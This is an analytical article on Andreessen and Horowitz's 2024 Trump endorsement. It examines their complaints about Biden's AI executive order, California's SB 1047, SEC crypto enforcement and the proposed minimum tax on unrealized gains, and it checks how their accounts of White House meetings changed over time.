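# Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on AI regulation as a reason for backing Trump in 2024

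## What Andreessen and Horowitz opposed before the election

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American venture capitalists who founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In July 2024 they endorsed Donald Trump for president and gave three policy reasons: a proposed tax on unrealized gains (the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold), the Biden administration's treatment of crypto, and its regulation of artificial intelligence. After Trump won, Andreessen put more emphasis on AI regulation. How much it counted in the endorsement is still open to argument, since in July 2024 there were few AI rules and they affected only a handful of companies.

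Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, as a student, and then co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz worked for him. The two started a16z in 2009. In a letter to a California state senator, a16z (2024) reported that by the summer of 2024 it had over $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm also invested early in Coinbase, the biggest American crypto exchange, and Andreessen sat on its board. By 2022, a16z had raised more than $7 billion for its crypto funds.

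Andreessen's support for Trump in 2024 was a departure, since he had mostly backed Democrats for president. He supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. In 2012, however, he backed the Republican Mitt Romney.

### Crypto under Gensler

The crypto grievance is easier to document. Gary Gensler, who became chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, held that most crypto tokens were securities under laws written in the 1930s and 1940s, and that the platforms trading them had to register much as stock exchanges do. Crypto companies answered that the old rules did not fit their products and asked for new ones, and Coinbase formally petitioned for them in July 2022. That November the exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and the industry lost much of the goodwill it had in Washington.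 In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase on successive days, and in December it rejected Coinbase's petition.

The crypto industry called the SEC's approach "regulation by enforcement", meaning that a company learned how the SEC interpreted the law only when it was sued, after it had built its product. Gensler's defenders thought the law was already clear enough and that FTX had shown the harm of waiting to act. The SEC was suing a company on whose board Andreessen sat, and nothing in federal AI policy had affected Andreessen Horowitz so directly.

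### The 2023 essay and Biden's order

Andreessen objected to AI regulation before any federal rule on it existed. He published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of about 7,000 words, on 6 June 2023. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Andreessen told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

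Much of the essay argues for optimism, but its political argument borrows a theory about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted alcohol banned out of conviction and bootleggers wanted it banned because they would sell more of it. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. He wrote that the bootleggers stood to profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that rules would shield from startups and open-source rivals (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He repeated the charge on a podcast the following month, adding that big companies wanted a market in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape rules to keep competitors out.

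Andreessen had therefore made the complaint before 2024 and did not invent it to justify endorsing Trump. The essay is weaker evidence of a complaint against Biden, because in it he criticizes companies at least as much as officials, and the licensing regime he attacks had only been proposed. Some of the barriers that worried him were not AI policy, and no president had created them to restrict AI. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, he feared that doctors' licensing and teachers' unions would keep AI out of medicine and schools.

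The first substantial federal action came on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It is a very long document, and most of it gives tasks to government agencies. The part that bound AI developers is section 4.2. There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The companies had to report:

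- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This kind of cutoff, called a compute threshold, rests on the assumption that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

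Section 4.2 required a company whose tests went badly to tell the government, but it did not require anyone to get a licence or approval, and it gave the government no power to stop the release. Biden also did not ban open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Section 4.6 of the order only told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report within 270 days on the risks and benefits of releasing weights.

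That consultation alarmed the firm most. Within days of the order, Martin Casado, an a16z partner, signed a letter to Biden with a group of researchers and investors. One signatory, McNamara (2023), summarised their fear in *Open Source AI* that the order's broad definitions would stifle open-source development and leave the field to large companies. The signatories also told Biden that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which was untrue, as Casado later conceded.

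Horowitz went to Washington at the end of January 2024 and met lawmakers and White House officials. He told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" and that the compute threshold would be too hard to enforce. He also blamed his own side for being absent when officials drafted the first round of policy. To counter fake content, he proposed digital keys checked by thousands of validators, so that nobody would have to trust a single company or administration. Blockchains work in roughly this way, so the firm's crypto and AI interests were not entirely separate.

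The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge, published the report on open weights that Biden had asked for, *Recommendations*, at the end of July 2024, two weeks after the endorsement. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to watch for signs of danger and keep the option of restrictions for later, and it discussed licensing before release as one form they might take. The firm was right that officials were considering such controls, but they had not adopted any.

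a16z partners later spoke of "executive orders that chilled innovation", as the summary of a 2025 podcast by Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, puts it. The firm's own investing shows little sign of a chill. It backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, by figures that TIME cited, and it was holding nearly 100 nine months after Biden signed the order. (A count of investments cannot, of course, reveal the companies that nobody founded.)

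### The firm enters politics

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the order, *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023) announced that a16z would "for the first time" support political candidates. Horowitz wrote that the firm would be non-partisan and would judge candidates on one issue, whether they favoured an "optimistic technology-enabled future". He wanted the law to govern how AI behaves, without "regulating math, FLOPs" or methods of research. (Compute thresholds are measured in FLOPs, or computing operations.) He also asked for clear rules on crypto that would drive out bad actors, and complained that the regulatory system for biology was built for an earlier age.

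The post, written before the election year began, already raised two of the three issues that the founders would give as reasons seven months later, with AI ahead of crypto. It didn't mention the third, tax. A critic in Tech Policy Press doubted that the announcement was anything new and thought the firm really wanted lightly taxed gains and lightly regulated portfolios. On that reading, tax was an unstated motive all along. The omission doesn't settle the question, since a firm that wants allies for its industry has good reason to talk about the future of humanity and leave out its tax bill.

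Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) also discussed why the political interests of "Big Tech" conflict with a good technological future in *Politics & the Future of Tech*, a podcast released on 2 April 2024. This was before the May 2024 White House meetings that Andreessen later stressed. Despite their hostility to large companies, both men signed a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft's two top executives on 1 November, four days before the election (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *AI for Startups*).

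### SB 1047

In 2024, a16z fought the California bill SB 1047 harder than any other AI regulation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1.

As lawmakers finally approved it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The harms it addressed were mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, and others as grave.

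The bill went well beyond the reporting that Biden's order required. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable one of those harms, and could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, plus penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model.

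a16z campaigned against the bill in public. On its podcast and website the partner Anjney Midha described founders as "blindsided", in an interview that a16z presented partly as a guide to what readers could do about the bill. In June the firm put out an open letter claiming that the bill would stifle open-source AI, and a week later Wiener published his answer, as Fortune (2024) reported. He compared the fight to the Jets and the Sharks. His answer, Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, was also addressed to the startup incubator Y Combinator, which had written a letter of its own. On 2 August a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied at length. Between them the two letters contain nearly all of the argument, and several of their claims can be checked against the text of the bill.

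The most inflammatory claim was Y Combinator's, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, and he was right. The early text required officers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury, and perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z wrote more carefully of "in some cases criminal liability", which was literally true of the perjury clause. Ramaswamy granted that an honest mistake is not perjury, but thought having to swear to the size of an unknown risk would frighten people anyway. The bill as passed has no perjury clause.

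The firm's case on startups was weak. Ramaswamy argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely had training costs above it. His evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million, but that doesn't show they spent that much on computing for one model. He also said that three existing models, from Google, Meta and (probably) OpenAI, had passed the computing threshold. But he compared the computing used to train them from scratch with 3 × 10^25, which was the threshold for modifying a covered model. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26.

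The letter is more persuasive about future models. If training compute was growing fourfold a year, as Ramaswamy noted, many more models would soon pass any fixed threshold of operations. He cited the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. But the bill also required that a model's training use more than $100 million of computing. State officials could not lower that floor, so models that cost less to train would not meet it, however many operations they used.

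a16z's strongest argument against SB 1047 concerned open-weight models. Wiener insisted that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open source, and in one respect the final text supports him, since the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled. But the developer's other duties also covered "derivatives", which included copies and altered versions. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut them off. A company that publishes the weights can do neither, yet before release it would have had to take reasonable care that versions other people later made did not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill therefore put a heavier burden on open release than on closed release, though it did not ban open release. Supporters of the bill would say the burden should be heavier, because nobody can recall published weights.

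Wiener overstated his case in two other places. He wrote that the state could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill as passed also allows penalties for a violation that creates an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and it lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. Wiener also assured the firms that they would gain nothing by leaving California, because the law would apply to any developer doing business there, wherever it had its headquarters. Ramaswamy answered, correctly, that the bill contains no such condition. But Ramaswamy's own position was awkward, because he argued both that SB 1047 reached unlawfully beyond the state's borders and that developers could escape it by leaving.

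The same letter presents a bigger difficulty for a16z. Since 2023 the firm had argued that AI rules serve large companies, and Ramaswamy warned that compliance costs would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech". But he also boasted that the bill had met pushback from "nearly every major developer", and OpenAI came out against it later that month. If SB 1047 favored the incumbents, their opposition is hard to explain. The firm could more plausibly say that a rule may help big companies whether or not they want it, but that argument is about compliance costs and has nothing to do with bootleggers.

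Wiener also complained that neither firm had offered him a realistic alternative. In his letter, Ramaswamy argues that regulation should target bad outcomes and leave innovation alone, and notes that creating bioweapons is already a crime, but he includes no draft language.

The legislature amended the bill twice more, on 19 and 22 August, according to *Bill Texts* from the tracking service LegiScan. The final version addressed several of Ramaswamy's objections. It dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator he had complained of, and gave part of the division's role to a nine-member board inside an existing agency. It also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", a standard that courts know well. A new $10 million floor for modified models protected small companies that adapt somebody else's open model.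 a16z continued to oppose the bill.

The California legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, saying that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection overlaps with a16z's dislike of compute thresholds, but it was hardly a call for less regulation. Exactly a year later he signed a successor by the same senator, a law on transparency for the largest models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

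It is unclear how much credit a16z deserves for the veto. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade". The blog Astral Codex Ten, which had supported the bill, judged a16z the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most politically influential. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, as did eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. The eight wrote to Newsom in August, according to a separate letter from House Science Committee Democrats. Elon Musk, by then Trump's most prominent supporter in the technology industry, favored the bill.

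Given who supported and opposed it, SB 1047 was a poor argument for voting Republican. California Democrats wrote the bill, the state's Democratic governor vetoed it, and a president has no power to veto a state bill. Neither founder is known to have used it as a reason to vote Republican. The Little Tech Agenda, the manifesto on behalf of startups ("Little Tech") that the two men published in early July 2024, does not mention the bill, which was still before the Assembly at the time.

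## The July 2024 endorsement and its three reasons

### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July, eleven days before the endorsement. They named no presidential candidate, though Andreessen had spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June. They wrote that America led the twentieth century because it was ahead in technology, wealth and military strength, each of which strengthened the other two. Startups, they argued, have always been at the front of technology, but large companies get the government to write rules that newcomers cannot meet, and a country that allows this stagnates. They concluded that bad policy toward startups weakens the whole country, including its armed forces.

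As evidence of stagnation, they pointed out that productivity grows more slowly now than it did before the 1970s, despite the computer and the internet. The slowdown is puzzling, but it is weak evidence against the government of 2024, because it began about fifty years ago and Silicon Valley grew rich during it.

They also announced how they would judge politicians. They would support those who support startups and oppose those who do not, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". A rule like this let them endorse Trump without defending anything else about him. Then came six complaints about the federal government:

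- regulators were using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain;
- regulators were now getting the go-ahead to do the same to AI;
- regulators were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked;
- regulators were stopping big companies from buying startups;
- defense and intelligence agencies favored established suppliers;
- the administration was proposing a tax on unrealized gains, which would "absolutely kill both startups and the venture capital industry".

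AI regulation gets one line, which depends on the line about crypto and describes something that was only starting to happen. The tax is the only item on the list that the founders predicted would kill startups.

It is odd for champions of "Little Tech" to complain about blocked acquisitions, since they are asking the government to let Big Tech buy more startups. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, called the agenda "a VC wish list" and argued that every item follows from what a16z owns. The firm holds crypto, so it wants the crypto industry to regulate itself. It holds AI startups, so it wants light regulation of AI. It opposes large companies when they compete with its startups and welcomes them as buyers, because venture investors get paid when a startup is sold.

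The founders never hid their financial interest. Horowitz opened the endorsement podcast by saying that "the future of our business" was at stake, along with the future of technology and of America. He also admitted that he was no expert on other areas of government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). Their answer to Karpf, in effect, is that startups and the country have the same interests. That is often true, but a rule can be good for the public and bad for a16z's portfolio, and the manifesto offers no way to tell when that happens. Still, Karpf's charge can't show which of the three reasons counted most, because the firm had a financial stake in all of them.

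### The podcast of 16 July

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*, endorsed Trump three days after a gunman tried to kill him. The podcast lasted 90 minutes, and they made it partly to explain themselves to friends and family who would be annoyed. (Horowitz apologized to his mother.)

On AI, Andreessen and Horowitz objected to Biden's executive order. According to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, Andreessen predicted that officials would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and asked whether they were ignorant or malevolent. The worry is that if the government controls who may run the largest computers, only companies like Microsoft and Google will qualify, and they will then set terms for everyone else. But the order imposed a reporting duty on the biggest companies and spared the rest, which is unlikely to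 create a cartel. The charge makes sense only as a prediction that reporting would turn into licensing.

The founders wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as Horowitz had in his December 2023 post. A compute threshold applies before anyone has used a model, while a law on uses would punish fraud, for example, whether or not the fraudster used AI. They argued that regulating the technology would eventually mean banning kinds of mathematics, and said the White House had replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics before.

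Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* prints long passages of the podcast, including Horowitz's analogy for rules made in advance. He compared them to outlawing cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. The analogy is poor because Biden's order outlawed nothing, and American carmakers have had to certify in advance that their models meet federal safety standards since the 1960s. Horowitz is more convincing when he doubts that officials can guess which dangers will appear, and when he worries that rules meant for an imaginary machine will burden an AI tutor. But he leaves out irreversible harm. If a model helps someone release a deadly pathogen, enforcing a law against releasing pathogens won't undo the damage.

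Trump's offer on AI was short. About ten days before they recorded the podcast, the founders had a three-hour dinner with him at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. On air they read out his platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" and support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", and Andreessen said that Trump had confirmed it. By Horowitz's account, Trump told them that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. Horowitz preferred this to what he took to be the White House view, that startups would not matter because only a few companies could field big models. He joked that officials had never heard of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, though this still requires someone to build the larger model. Trump had committed to repealing one order but had not promised to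 leave AI alone, and given that he found it "very scary", he might well decide to regulate it.

The crypto complaint was about what the government had already done. Horowitz thought that the SEC had sued "over 30 of our companies", according to DL News' *A16z founders tout Trump's crypto cred in endorsement*. The founders accused the agency of going outside the law to crush an industry one lawsuit at a time. They also faulted Biden personally for vetoing a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold crypto for their customers, even though Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had voted for it. Andreessen called the situation "totally intolerable". As Hetzner pointed out, neither man mentioned the crypto bubble or the fraud at FTX, which had done much to draw regulators' attention.

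The Republican platform promised to end the "unlawful and un-American crypto crackdown". Andreessen was surprised that it mentioned crypto at all and described the passage as "a flat-out blanket endorsement of the entire space". The founders also used crypto to explain their fear about AI, calling crypto "the foreshadowing of what's gonna happen in AI". On that view, the two reasons overlap, because the founders feared regulators would treat AI as they had treated crypto, acting first and writing the rules later.

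### What the tax would have done to a founder

Andreessen's argument about tax is the easiest to test, because the details are in the Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024). Biden proposed that people with more than $100 million in wealth pay a minimum tax of 25 percent on their total income, including unrealized gains. Andreessen objected that a founder's shares may be worth a fortune on paper while she has no cash. He said she would have to keep selling parts of her company to pay the tax, so she might as well take a job at Google, and added that "venture capital just ends".

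Suppose a founder's shares cost her almost nothing, are worth $300 million at the price of the last funding round, and make up nearly everything she owns. Leaving aside her salary, under the main rule she owes

25% × $300 million = $75 million.

She may pay the first year's bill in nine annual instalments, but each is still about $8.3 million. She doesn't have it, so she sells shares or borrows. So far Andreessen is right. He is also right that a "billionaire tax" with a $100 million threshold would reach people who are not billionaires. But the Treasury softened the tax near the threshold by capping it at half of a person's wealth above $100 million, so a founder whose only asset is a $120 million stake would owe $10 million instead of $30 million.

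But the Treasury had thought of the founder with no cash. It classed as "illiquid" anyone who held less than 20 percent of their wealth in tradeable assets, such as listed shares. An illiquid taxpayer could choose to leave private holdings out of the calculation altogether. The founder in the example qualifies easily, and her minimum tax drops from $75 million to roughly nothing. She pays for the delay when she eventually sells, through an extra charge of at most 10 percent of the gain. If she sells at $300 million, that is up to $30 million on top of ordinary capital gains tax. At the top rate of the time, 23.8 percent, she would pay about $71 million in ordinary tax and keep about $199 million. (She would keep less under the same budget's plan to tax the capital gains of high earners at ordinary income rates.)

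Hetzner and SiliconANGLE both described the proposal as a tax of 25 percent "annually", which wrongly suggests that the same gain would be taxed every year. Payments would count as credit toward the tax due on a later sale. If the gain disappeared, the Treasury's proposal provided for refunds, which would first go toward any unpaid instalments.

Rich investors with large holdings of both listed shares and private stakes had the most to fear. Someone with $1 billion, $300 million of it in listed shares, would be over the 20 percent limit and could not use the exemption, so paper gains on their private stakes would count too. That person is more likely to be a successful venture capitalist than a first-time founder. But it is hard to see how venture capital "just ends", because the tax was on very rich individuals and venture funds also raise money from institutions such as university endowments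 (Yale invests in a16z). Some rich people would probably have put less into startups, which could plausibly have made the industry somewhat smaller.

Andreessen also expected the threshold to fall and the rate to rise over time. His worry had some basis, since the Treasury didn't index the $100 million to inflation, but it concerned what later Congresses might do with a tax that the current one was not going to pass. Proskauer's *Summary of the Biden Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Green Book Tax Proposals* explained that the proposals were not even draft legislation. Alston & Bird expected no action on them while Republicans held the House, and listed the minimum tax among ideas that Biden had put forward before (*Green Book Previews Biden's 2025 Tax Reform Debate*, March 2024). The tax was the furthest of the founders' three grievances from happening, since the SEC was already suing crypto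 companies and Biden's AI order was in force.

### Words, airtime and money

Andreessen nevertheless called the tax "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard on top of everything else". This is fairly credible, because a man hiding a selfish motive would be unlikely to single out a tax on people worth over $100 million. But the final straw is the last reason, not necessarily the most important one, and "everything else" includes both AI and crypto.

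Horowitz emphasized technology policy instead. After he and Andreessen discussed the AI order, he described Europe's habit of "trying to stop the future before it happens" as "probably the most concerning thing for me". In October he wrote to his staff that the Biden administration had been "exceptionally destructive" on technology policy, "especially as it relates to Crypto/Blockchain and AI". He didn't mention tax. Their words suggest that the two men ranked their reasons for the joint endorsement differently.

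Andreessen and Horowitz spent about 23 minutes on AI, including nearly four on its military uses, compared with 15 on crypto and 13 on tax, according to the chapter list published with the video (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024). This is further evidence that AI worried them before the election, but it's poor evidence of how they ranked the three issues. AI was the newest and needed the most explaining, and 13 minutes is a long time to spend on a single tax proposal. People can also talk longest about what interests them and still vote on something else.

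The money went overwhelmingly to crypto. By May 2024 the firm had given $47 million to Fairshake and its sister committees, according to a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*. Fairshake backs or opposes candidates for Congress according to their views on crypto. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. In June the writer Molly White calculated that it had raised about $178 million, more than any other super PAC. Karpf noted that it had spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat, in a primary. The firm gave $25 million of its $47 million on 30 May, the same month as the White House meetings about AI that Andreessen later stressed. The day before the election, Bloomberg's *VC Firm a16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported the firm's next commitment.

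Some published figures for the founders' own giving are too high. Election filings attribute half of the firm's Fairshake money to each founder to show who owns the company, and databases can then count it twice. Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, reported that the gifts to Trump, by contrast, would be personal. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) reported that each man gave $2.5 million to Right For America, a pro-Trump super PAC, within days of Kamala Harris replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate, and that Andreessen gave Trump's campaign and the Republican Party another $844,600, the legal maximum. Andreessen's total to pro-Trump super PACs eventually reached at least $4.5 million, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Together,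 the two men gave nearly $8 million to Trump's side, about a sixth of what the firm had given the crypto committees by May.

These sums don't show which reasons for backing Trump mattered most. Fairshake spent its money on races for Congress, in both parties, so a16z would have had reason to fund it whoever was running for president. Crypto companies had also built a large political fund that the firm could join, while the AI industry had nothing comparable in 2024. The gifts do show that a16z was more willing to spend on crypto than on any other cause. The gifts to Trump are more relevant, but nobody can tell from a check to Right For America whether the donor was thinking of AI, crypto or his taxes.

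In the same October letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) printed in full, Horowitz told staff that he and his wife Felicia would make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Harris, because she had been a friend for more than ten years. He wrote that the firm's position would not change, since she had not yet stated her technology policy. In mid-October, Bloomberg found no record of the gift. In a Stanford talk released as The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz on Venture Capital and AI* (2026), he said that he had given $5 million to her campaign. No campaign may legally accept that much from one person, so most of it must have gone to other groups, as his letter suggested. If the figure is right, he gave twice as much to help Harris as he is known to have given to the pro-Trump super PAC.

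Horowitz had another reason besides friendship. He told the students that he knew Harris, "so I knew I could talk to her", whereas he had never been able to get a meeting with Biden. The founders had also complained about access in July 2024, and two years later Techdirt concluded that it had been the real motive and policy a pretext. That conclusion goes too far, given how long Andreessen had been attacking AI rules. The access explanation also fits crypto better than AI. By their own account, the founders had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department collected the reports under the AI order. Gensler, at the SEC, had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet.

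## What Andreessen says the White House told him about AI

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump won, Andreessen gave the podcaster Joe Rogan a new and more dramatic reason for the endorsement. He said that he had been in "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" that spring, and that officials had told him the government would control AI through two or three large companies and nobody should bother to start another. When Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump," according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

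He repeated the story to Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, in December 2024 and to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in January 2025. Horowitz, who was also at the meetings, gave a shorter version in February 2026. Both men had also discussed the White House's views on AI in their July 2024 podcast endorsing Trump, about two months after the meetings. Nobody is known to have published a recording or notes, so judging the story depends largely on how well these accounts agree.

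| Account | Who spoke for the government | Classifying the mathematics of AI | Only a few companies | Startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 podcast | Nobody named | Yes, given as verbatim | Yes, as something officials believed | Would not be important |
| Rogan, November 2024 | "They" | Absent from his account of the meetings | Yes, as a plan | Don't start them |
| Weiss, December 2024 | Nobody named | Yes | Yes, as a plan | Don't fund them |
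| Douthat, January 2025 | "Very senior people" | Yes, if necessary | Yes, as a plan | There will be none |
| Horowitz, February 2026 | One official, a man | Yes, as something the government could do | Not asked | Not asked |

### The remark about physics

The claim about secrecy has changed least. In July 2024, Andreessen recounted the White House's reply about banning mathematics and called it "verbatim". As Hetzner quotes him, the official said the government had turned whole areas of physics into state secrets in the nuclear era and "that research vanished", and that it would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

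Andreessen told Weiss much the same. In the Douthat interview, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints at length, he described the threat as conditional, with the government classifying mathematics or AI only "if we need to". Horowitz gave a still milder account to the interviewer AWG (2026) in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, saying he had raised the subject himself by arguing that anyone who restricts AI models is outlawing some mathematics. By his account, the official answered "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and still kept some of it secret.

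An exchange like this very probably took place. The founders described it within about two months, and both still tell it, although business partners who have told a story together for years are not independent witnesses. But Andreessen can't be quoting it exactly, since his wording changes each time. The difference matters because "we can" is a natural retort to someone who has just said a thing is impossible, while "we will" states a policy.

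The official had a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the material for them, and on using that material to generate power. The restriction applies even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to get a court order against The Progressive, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar material.

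Still, "entire areas of physics" is an exaggeration. Congress restricted information about weapons, nuclear fuel and reactors, and the government later released most of what concerned civilian power. University physicists kept studying the nucleus and publishing their findings. The Act also doesn't cover the mathematics of AI. Outside the nuclear field, officials mostly classify information under a presidential order. The order in force in 2024 applied only to information that the government owned, had produced or controlled. Officials would almost certainly have needed a new law to classify a startup's linear algebra. Horowitz told AWG that he didn't know which physics was still secret, but he wondered whether secrecy had helped slow physics since Einstein's day.

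### From forecast to ban

The claim about startups has become much stronger since July 2024. In the passage from that month that Techdirt prints, Horowitz made fun of White House officials for thinking they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies could field big models. The officials' view was a forecast, and a common one in 2024, because the cost of training the largest models was more than doubling every year. Neither Techdirt nor Hetzner quotes the founders as saying an official had told them not to start or fund companies.

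Andreessen's remark about an "OPEC of AI" comes closest to the later versions. But he also wondered whether officials were creating a cartel out of ignorance, which is a strange question if those versions are right and he had heard officials announce the plan two months before.

By November, Andreessen was describing the forecast as a plan. According to the machine transcript in Speak AI's *#2234*, he told Rogan that officials had said of AI startups, "There's no way that they can succeed," and then, "There's no way that we're gonna permit that to happen." The first remark could be about the cost of computing, but the second is a ban, and the July passages contain nothing like it.

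Andreessen told Weiss that officials had told investors "flat out" not to fund AI startups, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He also said they promised to "wrap" two or three big companies "in a government cocoon" and protect them from competition. Few officials would describe their own policy like that, so this part at least must be Andreessen's paraphrase. Media Research Center's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reprinted the passage when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, revived the story. Andreessen told Douthat that the ban extended to open source, and that the days when people could write code and release it on the internet were "over".

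Andreessen has also described the occasion differently. He told Rogan that officials were "taking us through their plans", but he told Douthat that the founders had laid out their own worries and officials had answered them. Horowitz also describes an argument, and people say rasher things in an argument than in a briefing. Horowitz doesn't mention startups, but that proves little, because AWG asked him only about classification.

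The founders weren't being cautious in July, when they quoted the physics remark and accused the government of setting up a cartel, so they probably weren't holding back the worst of it because they might still have had to deal with a second Biden administration. It seems more likely that an official predicted that startups could not compete at the frontier, said that the government would closely regulate the companies that could, and sounded as if he didn't mind. Andreessen had been warning since 2023 that rules would create a cartel, so he could easily have heard this as a plan, and his account of it may have become more definite as he retold it.

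What the founders did next fits a forecast better than a ban. In September 2024, with the election still undecided, a16z joined a $1 billion funding round for Safe Superintelligence, a three-month-old startup set up to build the most advanced kind of AI. In October Horowitz, who had heard whatever Andreessen heard, told his staff that he would give money to support Biden's vice president. (Both could have been bets that the plan would change.)

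### Who was in the room

Neither founder has said which official made these remarks. The only names come from the July podcast, where Horowitz mentioned Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. But in the excerpt that Techdirt prints, he named them as people the two founders had managed to see in Washington, to show how hard they had tried before giving up on Biden. He didn't say when they met any of the three or what they talked about, and he had already been to the White House in January 2024.

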